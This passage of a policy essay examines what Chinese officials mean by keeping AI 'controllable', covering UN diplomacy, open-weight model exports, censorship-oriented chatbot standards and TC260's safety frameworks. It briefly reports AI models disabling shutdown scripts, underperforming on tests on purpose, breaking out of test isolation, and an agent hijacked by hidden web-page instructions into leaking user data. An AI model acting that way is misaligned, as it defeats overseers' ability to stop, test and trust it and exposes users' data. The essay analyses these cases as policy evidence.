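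### Votes at the United Nations

The clearest case of this language winning diplomatic support came before WAICO. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power and data to use and develop AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution. It covers only non-military AI and, like most Assembly resolutions, is not binding.

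China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity building shows that China can assemble a very large majority when it talks about access. But the United States supported it too, and three months earlier China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote. Neither government treated the other's text as a defeat, so China's resolution is better evidence that capacity building is popular than that China was trying to isolate Washington.

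WAICO could make such majorities more dependable. Its 38 reported founders have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, and Blablová expects the organisation to become "a standing constituency" for China's positions there. Some members already use language similar to China's. At a WAICO meeting in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat asked for affordable, non-discriminatory access to AI and condemned "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase also used in the 2023 Initiative (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). But Iran has complained about sanctions in such terms for years, so it probably didn't get the phrase from China.

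Schaefer doubts that WAICO has achieved much yet. She notes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology were not particularly successful. In July she said she wanted to see a broader range of countries join WAICO. Nine more countries have joined since.

### Open-weight models as diplomacy

China's most effective offer may be its downloadable AI models, which need no treaty. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, often under licences that let anyone modify and sell them. Once a foreign user has downloaded such a model, no government can switch it off. After the events of June 2026, that was an obvious advantage over an American model that users reach through the developer's servers.

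Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Zheng that China hopes to create overseas markets for its technology by getting other countries to adopt its models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks the real competition is over which parts of the Chinese and American technology stacks the Global South adopts. He thinks China has a significant advantage there because its products cost less and Huawei has already built digital infrastructure in many developing countries. Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open models a chance "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack".

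By July 2026 Chinese models accounted for nearly 60 per cent of American firms' use of AI on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many models (The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*). The figure probably overstates their share of the whole market, since OpenRouter is likely to attract customers who care about price. It also suggests that the models can sell without Xi's language about historical injustice, since American firms presumably chose them because they were cheap and good enough.

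The companies also had commercial reasons for openness. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), they were behind the leaders and gave up revenue to gain foreign users' trust. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that openness could become the strategy's main weakness, because nobody can charge much for a model that others can run themselves. She warns that China could lead in capability and still fail to build profitable companies.

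If openness is mainly a strategy for a country that is behind, Chinese officials should become less keen on it as their companies catch up. There are signs of this. Nine days before Xi praised open source in Shanghai, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed restrictions on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of any model that reaches 10²⁶ calculations in training or two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

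ChinaTalk points out that the first threshold is the same as the one in the American framework of January 2025. So Chinese officials have borrowed a number from the kind of rule they condemn. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", the phrase Xi had used in July (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*).

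The draft still allows some openness. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures for other open-source exports. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services. In The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, the consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu says China's leaders prefer this structure, which keeps research and intellectual property at home and sells access abroad. For a customer in Kenya, buying that access would be much like buying it from an American company, including the risk that the supplier's government cuts it off.

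The draft is also compatible with real concern about danger, because some safety researchers want to limit the spread of powerful models' weights. However, ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property. In July, when the controls were still a rumour, Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was worry about alignment or about leaking know-how. The published draft makes worry about know-how the more likely motive, because a model's rank in global use reflects its commercial value much more than its danger.

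### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials describe development as part of fairness and reject the claim that their interest in it is a cover for rivalry. In July 2026, Xi compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". If AI matters that much, countries that miss it may stay poor for generations. Rules that deal only with the dangers of advanced systems would then protect people in rich countries and leave everyone else no better off.

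Analysts told CNA that Xi's warning draws on a story about what China lost by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Chinese leaders have told their own people that story for decades, so they probably didn't invent the grievance to please foreign governments.

They also insist that AI should be governed mainly through the UN, because every state has a seat there. Xi called for cooperation within the UN framework, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Xi Touts Open-Source AI and Takes a Swipe at U.S. Dominance*. The 2025 Action Plan supported the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Chinese government presented WAICO as a complement to the UN's work. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*).

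The claim about the UN is only partly convincing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 writes in the CEIAS collection that China prefers UN processes in which governments decide among themselves over those that also give companies and civil society a role. This preference is as consistent with a long-standing Chinese belief about sovereignty as with a plan to beat the United States.

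The argument about fairness is harder to dismiss. Guterres made a similar one in Shanghai, and a government official in a country without data centres could reasonably believe it whatever China's motives are. Costigan doubts that China will deliver. China's claim to belong to the developing world becomes less plausible as its power grows, and she expects it to put its own political preferences before its promises of diversity when the two conflict. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data.

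### From useful to insincere

The evidence so far shows that the language is useful to China, but Chinese leaders may still mean it. Small island states likewise gain money and attention from their accurate warnings about rising seas.

Whether or not Chinese leaders fear advanced AI, they would object to chip controls, which hurt their companies, and they would court developing countries. Their complaints about monopoly and offers of training are therefore almost no evidence of whether they have that fear. To learn more, an observer has to look for things that a government would say or do only if it were afraid, or only if it were not.

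A bid for position may not explain Xi's mention of loss of control, which seems to be of little use in a sales pitch to developing countries. The foreign leaders who came to Shanghai mostly wanted technology and practical help, and Iran's representatives in Beijing asked for access, an ethics department and action against military AI. Warnings about AI escaping its makers' control could put customers off, and they are especially awkward for a country that exports open-weight models, which nobody can recall if something goes wrong. They could also draw attention to studies, cited by Blablová, in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

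In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu suggests one strategic reason for raising the subject all the same. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign audiences that it understands their worries, particularly in markets where adoption will affect the competition with American companies. On this account, a credible leader in AI has to mention loss of control. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether any action will follow.

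Developing countries have rarely raised the risk of losing control of AI, but Mozambique, now a WAICO member, warned the Security Council in 2023 about models that surpass their creators' control. A speaker who wants the support of many governments might therefore have a reason to include the subject.

Another possible audience is Washington. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that the two countries should work together to keep AI "always under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump, speaking at the APEC meeting there, said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) put the contrast in its headline. A purely strategic speaker would hope for such coverage, since Xi looked responsible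 without giving anything up.

A strategic speaker could therefore have good reasons to add half a sentence about loss of control. The Politburo study session of January 2026 is slight evidence against that explanation. Xi raised a similar alarm there in front of Party leaders, who did not need to be persuaded to buy Chinese models, though he was discussing future technologies in general. Schaefer's prediction is harder to reconcile with the explanation. She reads the July speech as a sign that Chinese regulators will test models more before release and set stricter rules on what companies may publish. Those measures would slow Chinese companies, and developing countries that want cheap models have no reason to ask for them. If she is right, part of Xi's message was for Chinese officials and companies, who would have to work out what he wanted them to control.

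## The view that "safety" chiefly means the Party's control

According to the third explanation, Chinese leaders mean what they say about controlling AI, but they fear for the political order more than for human survival. They worry most about AI that spreads forbidden ideas or gives someone other than the Party power over society. They describe these dangers in the same words that scientists use when they worry about AI escaping human control.

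On this view, Chinese officials are sincere, and the best evidence for it is the rules they write for Chinese companies. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024), Creemers writes that managing risk is a first priority for China with new technologies, particularly where undesirable content threatens "regime integrity". Arcesati adds that regulators were turning companies' obligations into technical standards meant partly to stop chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, made the fullest case for this view in 2025, soon after China published its Action Plan.

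### Two words with several meanings

If a Chinese regulator writes that a chatbot must pass an *anquan* assessment before it goes on sale, the test depends on what *anquan* means. If it means safety, the testers look for harmful mistakes such as bad medical advice. If it means cybersecurity, they look for ways to steal data or hijack the system. If it means political security, they check how the chatbot answers questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square.

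China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required assessments of this kind. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that they were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights.

But *anquan* does not always refer to content. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision on supervising AI *anquan* dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so Sheehan is confident that the Committee did not use the word to mean censorship. A follow-up article in the Party newspaper People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

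*Kekong*, or "controllable", is just as flexible. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to human control of a machine. The invented sentences below show how much the choice of meaning matters.

| Meaning of "controllable" | Example sentence | Policy that follows |
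|---|---|---|
| Human control | "The AI in our power grid must be controllable, so that engineers can stop it at any time." | Off switches, and tests of whether the system obeys them |
| Cybersecurity | "The AI in our power grid must be controllable, so that no intruder can take it over." | Code audits and repairs of weak points |
| Independence from foreign technology | "The AI in our power grid must be controllable, so that no foreign supplier can cut it off." | Chinese chips and models, even where foreign ones work better |
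| Political control | "The AI that answers the public's questions must be controllable, so that it does not contradict the Party." | Content filters and tests of political answers |

An official who calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI without elaborating can please engineers, the security services, Chinese chipmakers and censors at once. Sheehan thinks that when senior leaders used to use the phrase, they mostly meant national security and China's own control of the technology.

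One rule can also serve several meanings of "safety". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), from the national standards committee TC260, required companies that built a service on someone else's model to choose one that the authorities had on file. The rule gives the government a say over the model's political content and steers companies away from unfiled foreign models.

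### Colville's argument

Colville was replying to people who believe that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. He names Jack Clark and the Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. A year earlier, Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) had introduced an interview with Sheehan by suggesting that Chinese attitudes "may be at a turning point".

In the 2025 article, Colville still thinks that scientists and policymakers in both countries are right to discuss catastrophic risks, but he argues that much of what the Chinese state calls AI safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". His main evidence is a national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers are to test their models for these risks with a bank of at least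 2,000 questions, updated monthly.

Colville adds that a company can't legally launch a model in China until it has filed the model with the Cyberspace Administration and met the agency's standards. For a Chinese developer, then, a "safe" model is first of all one that the regulator finds politically acceptable.

The standard does not include the questions, but Colville found a set of sample questions that sellers marketed as a supplement to it. An organisation that played a key part in drafting the standard helped write them. In these samples, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as "undermining national unity". Academic research and public art can count as extremism.

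He then asked chatbots from Zhipu AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. In reply to another question, Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

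This is a very small test. Colville reports one question to all three models and one further answer from Zhipu's model, with no repeat trials and no Western models for comparison. The test shows that political limits apply to the finished products, which few people would dispute, but not how much work the companies do on other dangers.

He also uses the scientists' own concerns to argue against the idea of convergence. Benjamin Hilton, a writer on AI safety, includes in his list of AI's catastrophic risks the possibility that it could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. By that standard, some of what Chinese regulators do for the sake of *anquan* is one of the dangers.

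### What the standard contains

The standard has two English titles because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The State Administration for Market Regulation's Chinese edition (2025) gives the official English title as *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* because it thinks the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

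Colville wrongly dates the standard to March 2025 and credits it to the Cyberspace Administration. The market regulator and the national standards agency issued it on 25 April. His attribution is close, though, because the committee that proposed the standard, TC260, works under the Cyberspace Administration, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

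He also makes the standard sound more binding than it is on paper. It is formally "recommended", and the list of risks and the 2,000 questions are in appendices marked "for reference". But the main text requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks, so a company that follows the standard has to use the list. The drafters also say that the standard supports the filing system. Companies were to carry out the assessment in its 2024 forerunner when they filed, and to submit the results. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public therefore has little choice but to run the tests.

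The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". Incitement to subvert state power comes first, followed by harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property.
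- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

A European regulator would recognise most of this list. Political risks come first but are only part of it. The drafters do give that first group extra weight. They ask for a library of banned keywords with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and they set no minimum for the rest.

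The refusal tests show more about the kind of control the drafters want. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which covers China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics and can't pass by refusing to discuss it.

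A change between the two versions supports Colville's argument better than anything in his article. TC260 told companies in the 2024 document to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard omits these warnings and includes no tests for these dangers.

When the drafters decided what companies should be able to show an inspector, they kept the political tests and left out runaway AI. They may have thought that a general warning did not belong in a standard for inspecting chatbots. Some of the same dangers do appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, but it is not binding.

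### The companies' commitments of December 2024

Colville and Singer disagree most directly about the AI Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed in December 2024. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the work on the commitments, and a think tank under the same ministry announced them.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compares the Chinese companies' commitments with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among those 16. Both sets of signatories promise to have testers attack their models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety.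 Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

He attributes the separate document to a habit of Chinese policymaking. Officials often launch a domestic version of an international idea, in the Party's own language, before they accept the international one. For example, they announced the 2023 Initiative shortly before China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

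Colville thinks Singer has mistaken shared vocabulary for shared aims. He reports that ten of the 17 companies contributed to the generative AI standard, and its preface names DeepSeek, Qihoo, Baidu and units of Alibaba and Huawei among the drafters. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew what regulators expected when they promised to make AI safe. The bank of 2,000 questions also gave them an officially approved form of red-teaming. Colville therefore sees the promise as part of a Party-led programme that puts political security first.

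The overlap is weaker evidence than he suggests. Companies in many countries help write the standards they must meet, and a developer can test a model for both forbidden opinions and dangerous abilities. Colville himself notes that two scientists who contributed to the standard had also co-written a paper with Singer and Sheehan on international AI safety, so the same experts evidently work on both subjects.

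Singer's case also has a weak point, which he points out himself. The Seoul signatories promised to define red lines, meaning levels of risk that their models must not cross, and to say what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese companies made no such promise, though they added commitments on data, critical infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy.

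He also expects the Chinese commitments to carry weight because the same industry alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for national regulations. But those regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and Sheehan describes both as rules about online content. If the commitments follow that precedent, they could become law and still serve the purpose Colville describes.

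### The essay in the Party's theory journal

Arcesati did not name the essay she cited for a broader idea of human control, but it is very probably "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans", which appeared in the journal *Qiushi* under the pen name Wen Ping. The subject matches her description, although the online version is dated 15 July, two days before Xi's speech rather than one. Sinocism has published an edited machine translation.

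Wen asks whether people will give up independent judgment and submit to algorithms, and whether work will shrink to labelling data for machines. Wen sees a "deeper danger" when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question how it works, which turns people into "data nodes". Wen draws on Marx, who saw machines as extensions of human powers that should not come to dominate people, and on Confucius, who said that a gentleman is not a vessel.

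In Wen's essay, people lose control by handing it over, one decision at a time. Wen does not mention AI that deceives its makers, copies itself or resists shutdown, and this gradual loss differs from the sudden escape that many scientists warn about. But the essay still expresses a fear about humanity's future and does not call for censorship, so it doesn't fully fit Colville's view either.

Its remedies are closer to ordinary Chinese policy: new laws, ethics reviews, traceable and explainable systems, and legal responsibility for companies. Wen writes that the more powerful the technology, "the more promptly institutional norms must keep pace". Xi made almost the same connection in Shanghai, just before he mentioned loss of control. Wen may therefore be a better guide than the scientists' statements to what Xi meant by control.

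The essay can also be used to justify Party control. Wen objects to the idea that algorithms should dominate business, society and the design of institutions, and wants institutions to set the limits. In China, the Party decides what those institutions do. Wen hopes that citizens will keep the ability to question what an algorithm tells them, but under the generative AI standard, developers should bring their models' answers closer to "mainstream perception".

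### Where the two aims meet and where they part

Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville on more than his article suggests. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. They disagree with him about whether officials are now adding other concerns. In their account, the Party also fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control", so a Party leader's fear of humans losing control of AI can also be a fear of the Party losing control.

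So the prominence of censorship in Chinese rules does not show that officials are indifferent to runaway AI. The third explanation also does not easily account for some of the evidence, such as the 2024 decision that put AI beside biosecurity. Another example is the warning of existential risk that Singer and colleagues found in the Chinese founding text of CnAISDA, since regulating what a chatbot says about Taiwan would not require such a warning.

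Stricter rules would not show whether "safety" chiefly means the Party's control, either. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe control and growth as competing aims, and the balance between them has shifted since 2017 as leaders' views of China's technology and economy have changed. Officials who feel confident about the technology and the economy might tighten control for the same political reasons as before.

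Many of the tools serve both aims. The Chinese standard already calls for continuous monitoring, emergency measures, checks for hidden backdoors, and new assessments after major updates. Regulators who make companies test public chatbots before launch could add questions about weapons or self-copying without building a new system. They could use the same power to suspend a chatbot that insults the Party or one that attacks a bank. Records that trace an output to its source would help police find a dissident or engineers find a faulty model.

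The two aims also call for oversight at different stages. Content control matters most once the public can read what a model writes, so the standard covers services offered to the public. But a model can become dangerous earlier, while a company is still developing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and China's filing system for public chatbots would probably not have caught a similar accident. A government that feared runaway AI would want to inspect the most capable models during development, even if no customer ever used them.

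The pass mark would also have to rise. A company can filter a chatbot's answers and retrain the model if one answer in ten breaks the rules on content, but nobody would accept a model that escaped from its test environment that often.

Open-weight models create another conflict. Once a company publishes a model's weights, foreign users can remove its political limits, which does little harm to order inside China. They can remove its other safeguards just as easily, and a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous wherever it runs. Censors could therefore tolerate a release abroad that officials who feared a catastrophe would want to stop.

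The two aims also conflict over honesty. Many safety researchers want models to be truthful about their knowledge and actions, because people can't easily correct a system that misleads them. A developer who trains a model to deny well-known facts about Taiwan is at least practising how to make a model untruthful.

Finally, a chatbot's political mistake embarrasses its maker and the officials who approved it, so both have reason to keep it quiet. But if a model copied itself out of a Chinese laboratory, other laboratories and governments would need to know within hours.

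## Evidence from rules and practice inside China

Chinese leaders could give the same speech about losing control of AI under any of the three explanations, because a speech requires them to give up almost nothing. Their treatment of Chinese AI companies is better evidence. A restriction slows an industry that the government badly wants to succeed, so officials need a strong reason to impose one.

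### Cheap words and costly acts

A costly signal is an act that requires a government to give something up, so a government would be unlikely to take it without having the concern it claims to have. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more such an act can reveal about that concern than a speech.

Suppose an observer gives even odds to two possibilities: China's leaders are concerned about losing control of AI, or they are only positioning themselves against the United States. Concerned leaders would give a speech about the danger with probability 0.9. Leaders who were only positioning would give it with probability 0.8, because it makes them look responsible. After the speech, the probability that they are concerned is

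0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The speech raised the observer's estimate that the leaders are concerned from 50 per cent to 53. Suppose instead that the leaders hold back a profitable Chinese model because it failed a test for dangerous abilities. Concerned leaders might do this with probability 0.4, since it is expensive even for them, and leaders who were only positioning might do it with probability 0.05. Starting from 50 per cent, the observer's estimate would rise to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or 89 per cent.

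Inaction is also evidence, but weaker. In the example, concerned leaders take no costly action with probability 0.6 and unconcerned leaders with probability 0.95, so an observer who sees no such action should lower the estimated probability that the leaders are concerned from 50 per cent to 39. Ten speeches would raise it to 76 per cent if each were independent. But Chinese officials repeat agreed phrases, so ten of their speeches are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

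A costly act can also point to a different worry. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed launching chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, CNA reports. The delay was expensive, but the rules mainly concerned content, so it is evidence for the third explanation. The table gives rough expectations for four kinds of act. These are judgements, and readers may disagree with some.

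| What the government might do | If leaders fear losing control of AI | If they want position against the United States | If they want political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish guidance that mentions runaway AI | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Delay chatbots over their political answers | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| Require tests for weapons knowledge or self-copying before release | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
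| Stop the open release of a strong model because it is dangerous | Possible | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

Leaders can be motivated by both concern and positioning, so choosing between the two is a simplification. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu describes officials paying more attention to model safety as Chinese companies caught up. Catching up would strengthen both motives, because a country with models near the frontier has more reason to worry about them and more reason to show foreign customers that it does. On this account, officials would talk more about safety as Chinese models improved, whichever motive was stronger, so the timing of Xi's remarks can't show which one was. Lu adds that China still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which companies build their products.

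### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the most detailed official Chinese thinking about dangerous AI. The standards committee TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Version 1.0 introduced the scenario of an AI that copies itself and seeks power, and version 2.0 added that a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence might come first, according to CNA.

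TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that many of the country's leading experts on AI policy and testing worked on it, along with companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is voluntary guidance that covers nearly thirty risks and suggests technical countermeasures.

The drafters warn that people could lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that terrorists might obtain it through AI systems that retrieve outside documents. They want developers to keep such material out of training data. In this passage, "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people, which could happen even if AI systems do what they are told.

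An appendix on trustworthy AI covers disobedient systems. Its first principle is that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" it suggests "circuit breakers", which would cut off a system, and "one-click control", which would let an operator take over at once. These are sensible precautions against a system that malfunctions, but a system that tried to avoid being stopped might disable them.

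Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters point out that a flaw in a published model can spread to everything others build on it, and that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. But the only remedy they propose is for developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which would do nothing about a model that is dangerous because it works well. Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying.

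Version 2.0 has the same overall structure as 1.0 but sorts risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. The drafters also wrote more about jobs and people's growing dependence on AI. Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) describes the main change as a shift from a static list of risks to managing an AI system throughout its life. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it brought existential risks into policy.

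### Who the frameworks are for

The frameworks would be little better as evidence than the speeches if officials wrote them mainly for foreigners, and there are some signs that they did. TC260 published official English translations of versions 1.0 and 2.0, and the drafters of 2.0 said that the first version was meant to implement the 2023 Initiative.

Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. It had released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the UN, China instead presented its offer to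 help other countries adopt AI.

Their argument also applies to version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the same event, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, infers from version 3.0's English edition that officials were clearly aiming at Western readers, but the earlier versions had English editions too. Better evidence that China uses the framework with foreign audiences is that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it the next day when reporters asked him about American warnings, as ETV Bharat reported. The frameworks have also earned China some credit abroad. The International AI Safety Report 2026 highlighted version 2.0, according to China Daily.

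So officials wrote the frameworks mostly for use at home and then showed them to foreigners. This counts against the view that the language is only positioning, since instructions to Chinese standards bodies would do little to win over Kenya or Indonesia. But it is only slight evidence of real fear, because guidance commits the government to little more than a speech does. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests a bureaucratic motive as well. It describes the Cyberspace Administration as being in no hurry to issue more binding rules on AI and as using the yearly framework to keep its influence.

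### Version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) expresses more alarm than earlier versions. Its Chinese preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself and to accelerate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The framework also proposes studying common rules for responding to "catastrophic" (*zainanxing*) risks, a word that appears in none of China's four main diplomatic texts on AI.

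Some of the dangers have already occurred. The drafters cite industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and others that recognised a test and performed badly on purpose. They also mention models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The shutdown example directly challenges the "one-click control" of version 2.0.

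The drafters' categories also help explain Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and hardware; application risks come from the way people use AI; and secondary risks come from AI's wider effects. The drafters count a model's deception of its testers as an inherent risk and AI escaping human control as a secondary one. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, secondary risks entered the frameworks with version 2.0, so Xi was probably using the drafters' vocabulary in July 2026. If so, both halves of his phrase could refer to AI that people cannot fully control.

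Other parts of version 3.0 fit the other two explanations. In a chapter on technical flaws, the drafters list among AI's inherent risks "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, which is a complaint about the United States. OhmyNews also reports that the principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, and that the risks include threats to ideological security. A regulator could start from this framework whether the aim was to stop runaway AI, block American influence or block unwelcome opinions. The drafters also call innovation and development the "first priority".

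### What has become binding

Chinese regulators turn guidance into obligations quickly in some areas. They have required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. They have been much slower to act on frontier risks.

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI, in which the state promises to support research, supply data and computing power, and improve risk monitoring. The article creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The Straits Times reports that Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation.

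In early 2026, legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed that a national AI law require developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises, including any that result from loss of control. A second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, proposed rules on warning, emergency response and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI thinks these proposals make a national AI law more likely to cover such risks, but considers it unclear whether China will pass one.

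The government has done more to prepare for emergencies. Its 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so officials evidently think a serious AI accident is possible. But emergency plans mostly assign duties to officials, and this one does not require developers to do any testing.

Regulators have gone furthest on AI agents, partly because OpenClaw, an agent that people can install on their own computers, spread rapidly in China early in 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the computer emergency response centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak its user's data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the tool's lobster mascot, that OpenClaw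 could spread misinformation. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it.

These officials responded quickly to a real problem by issuing advice. They worried mostly about hacking, leaks and misinformation, which would have concerned them even without the idea of a rogue AI.

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to CNA, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. This is the first requirement on developers whose official wording matches the scientists' concern. But it is vague, because a company can improve its ability a little and still be unable to stop an agent.

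A more exact rule may follow, because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard set a pass mark for escapes from test environments, it would be a credible signal because of the burden it would impose, particularly if it applied to models that companies had not yet released. A standard that required only user consent and data protection would be consistent with any of the three motives.

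TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked members at the first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. But TC260's priorities for the year, as listed by Concordia AI, are closer to ordinary consumer and industrial safety. They include grading the security of AI applications, protecting personal data and regulating chatbots that imitate human companions. The list also includes agent safety and technical guardrails, but not weapons knowledge or self-copying.

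### Limits on open-weight releases

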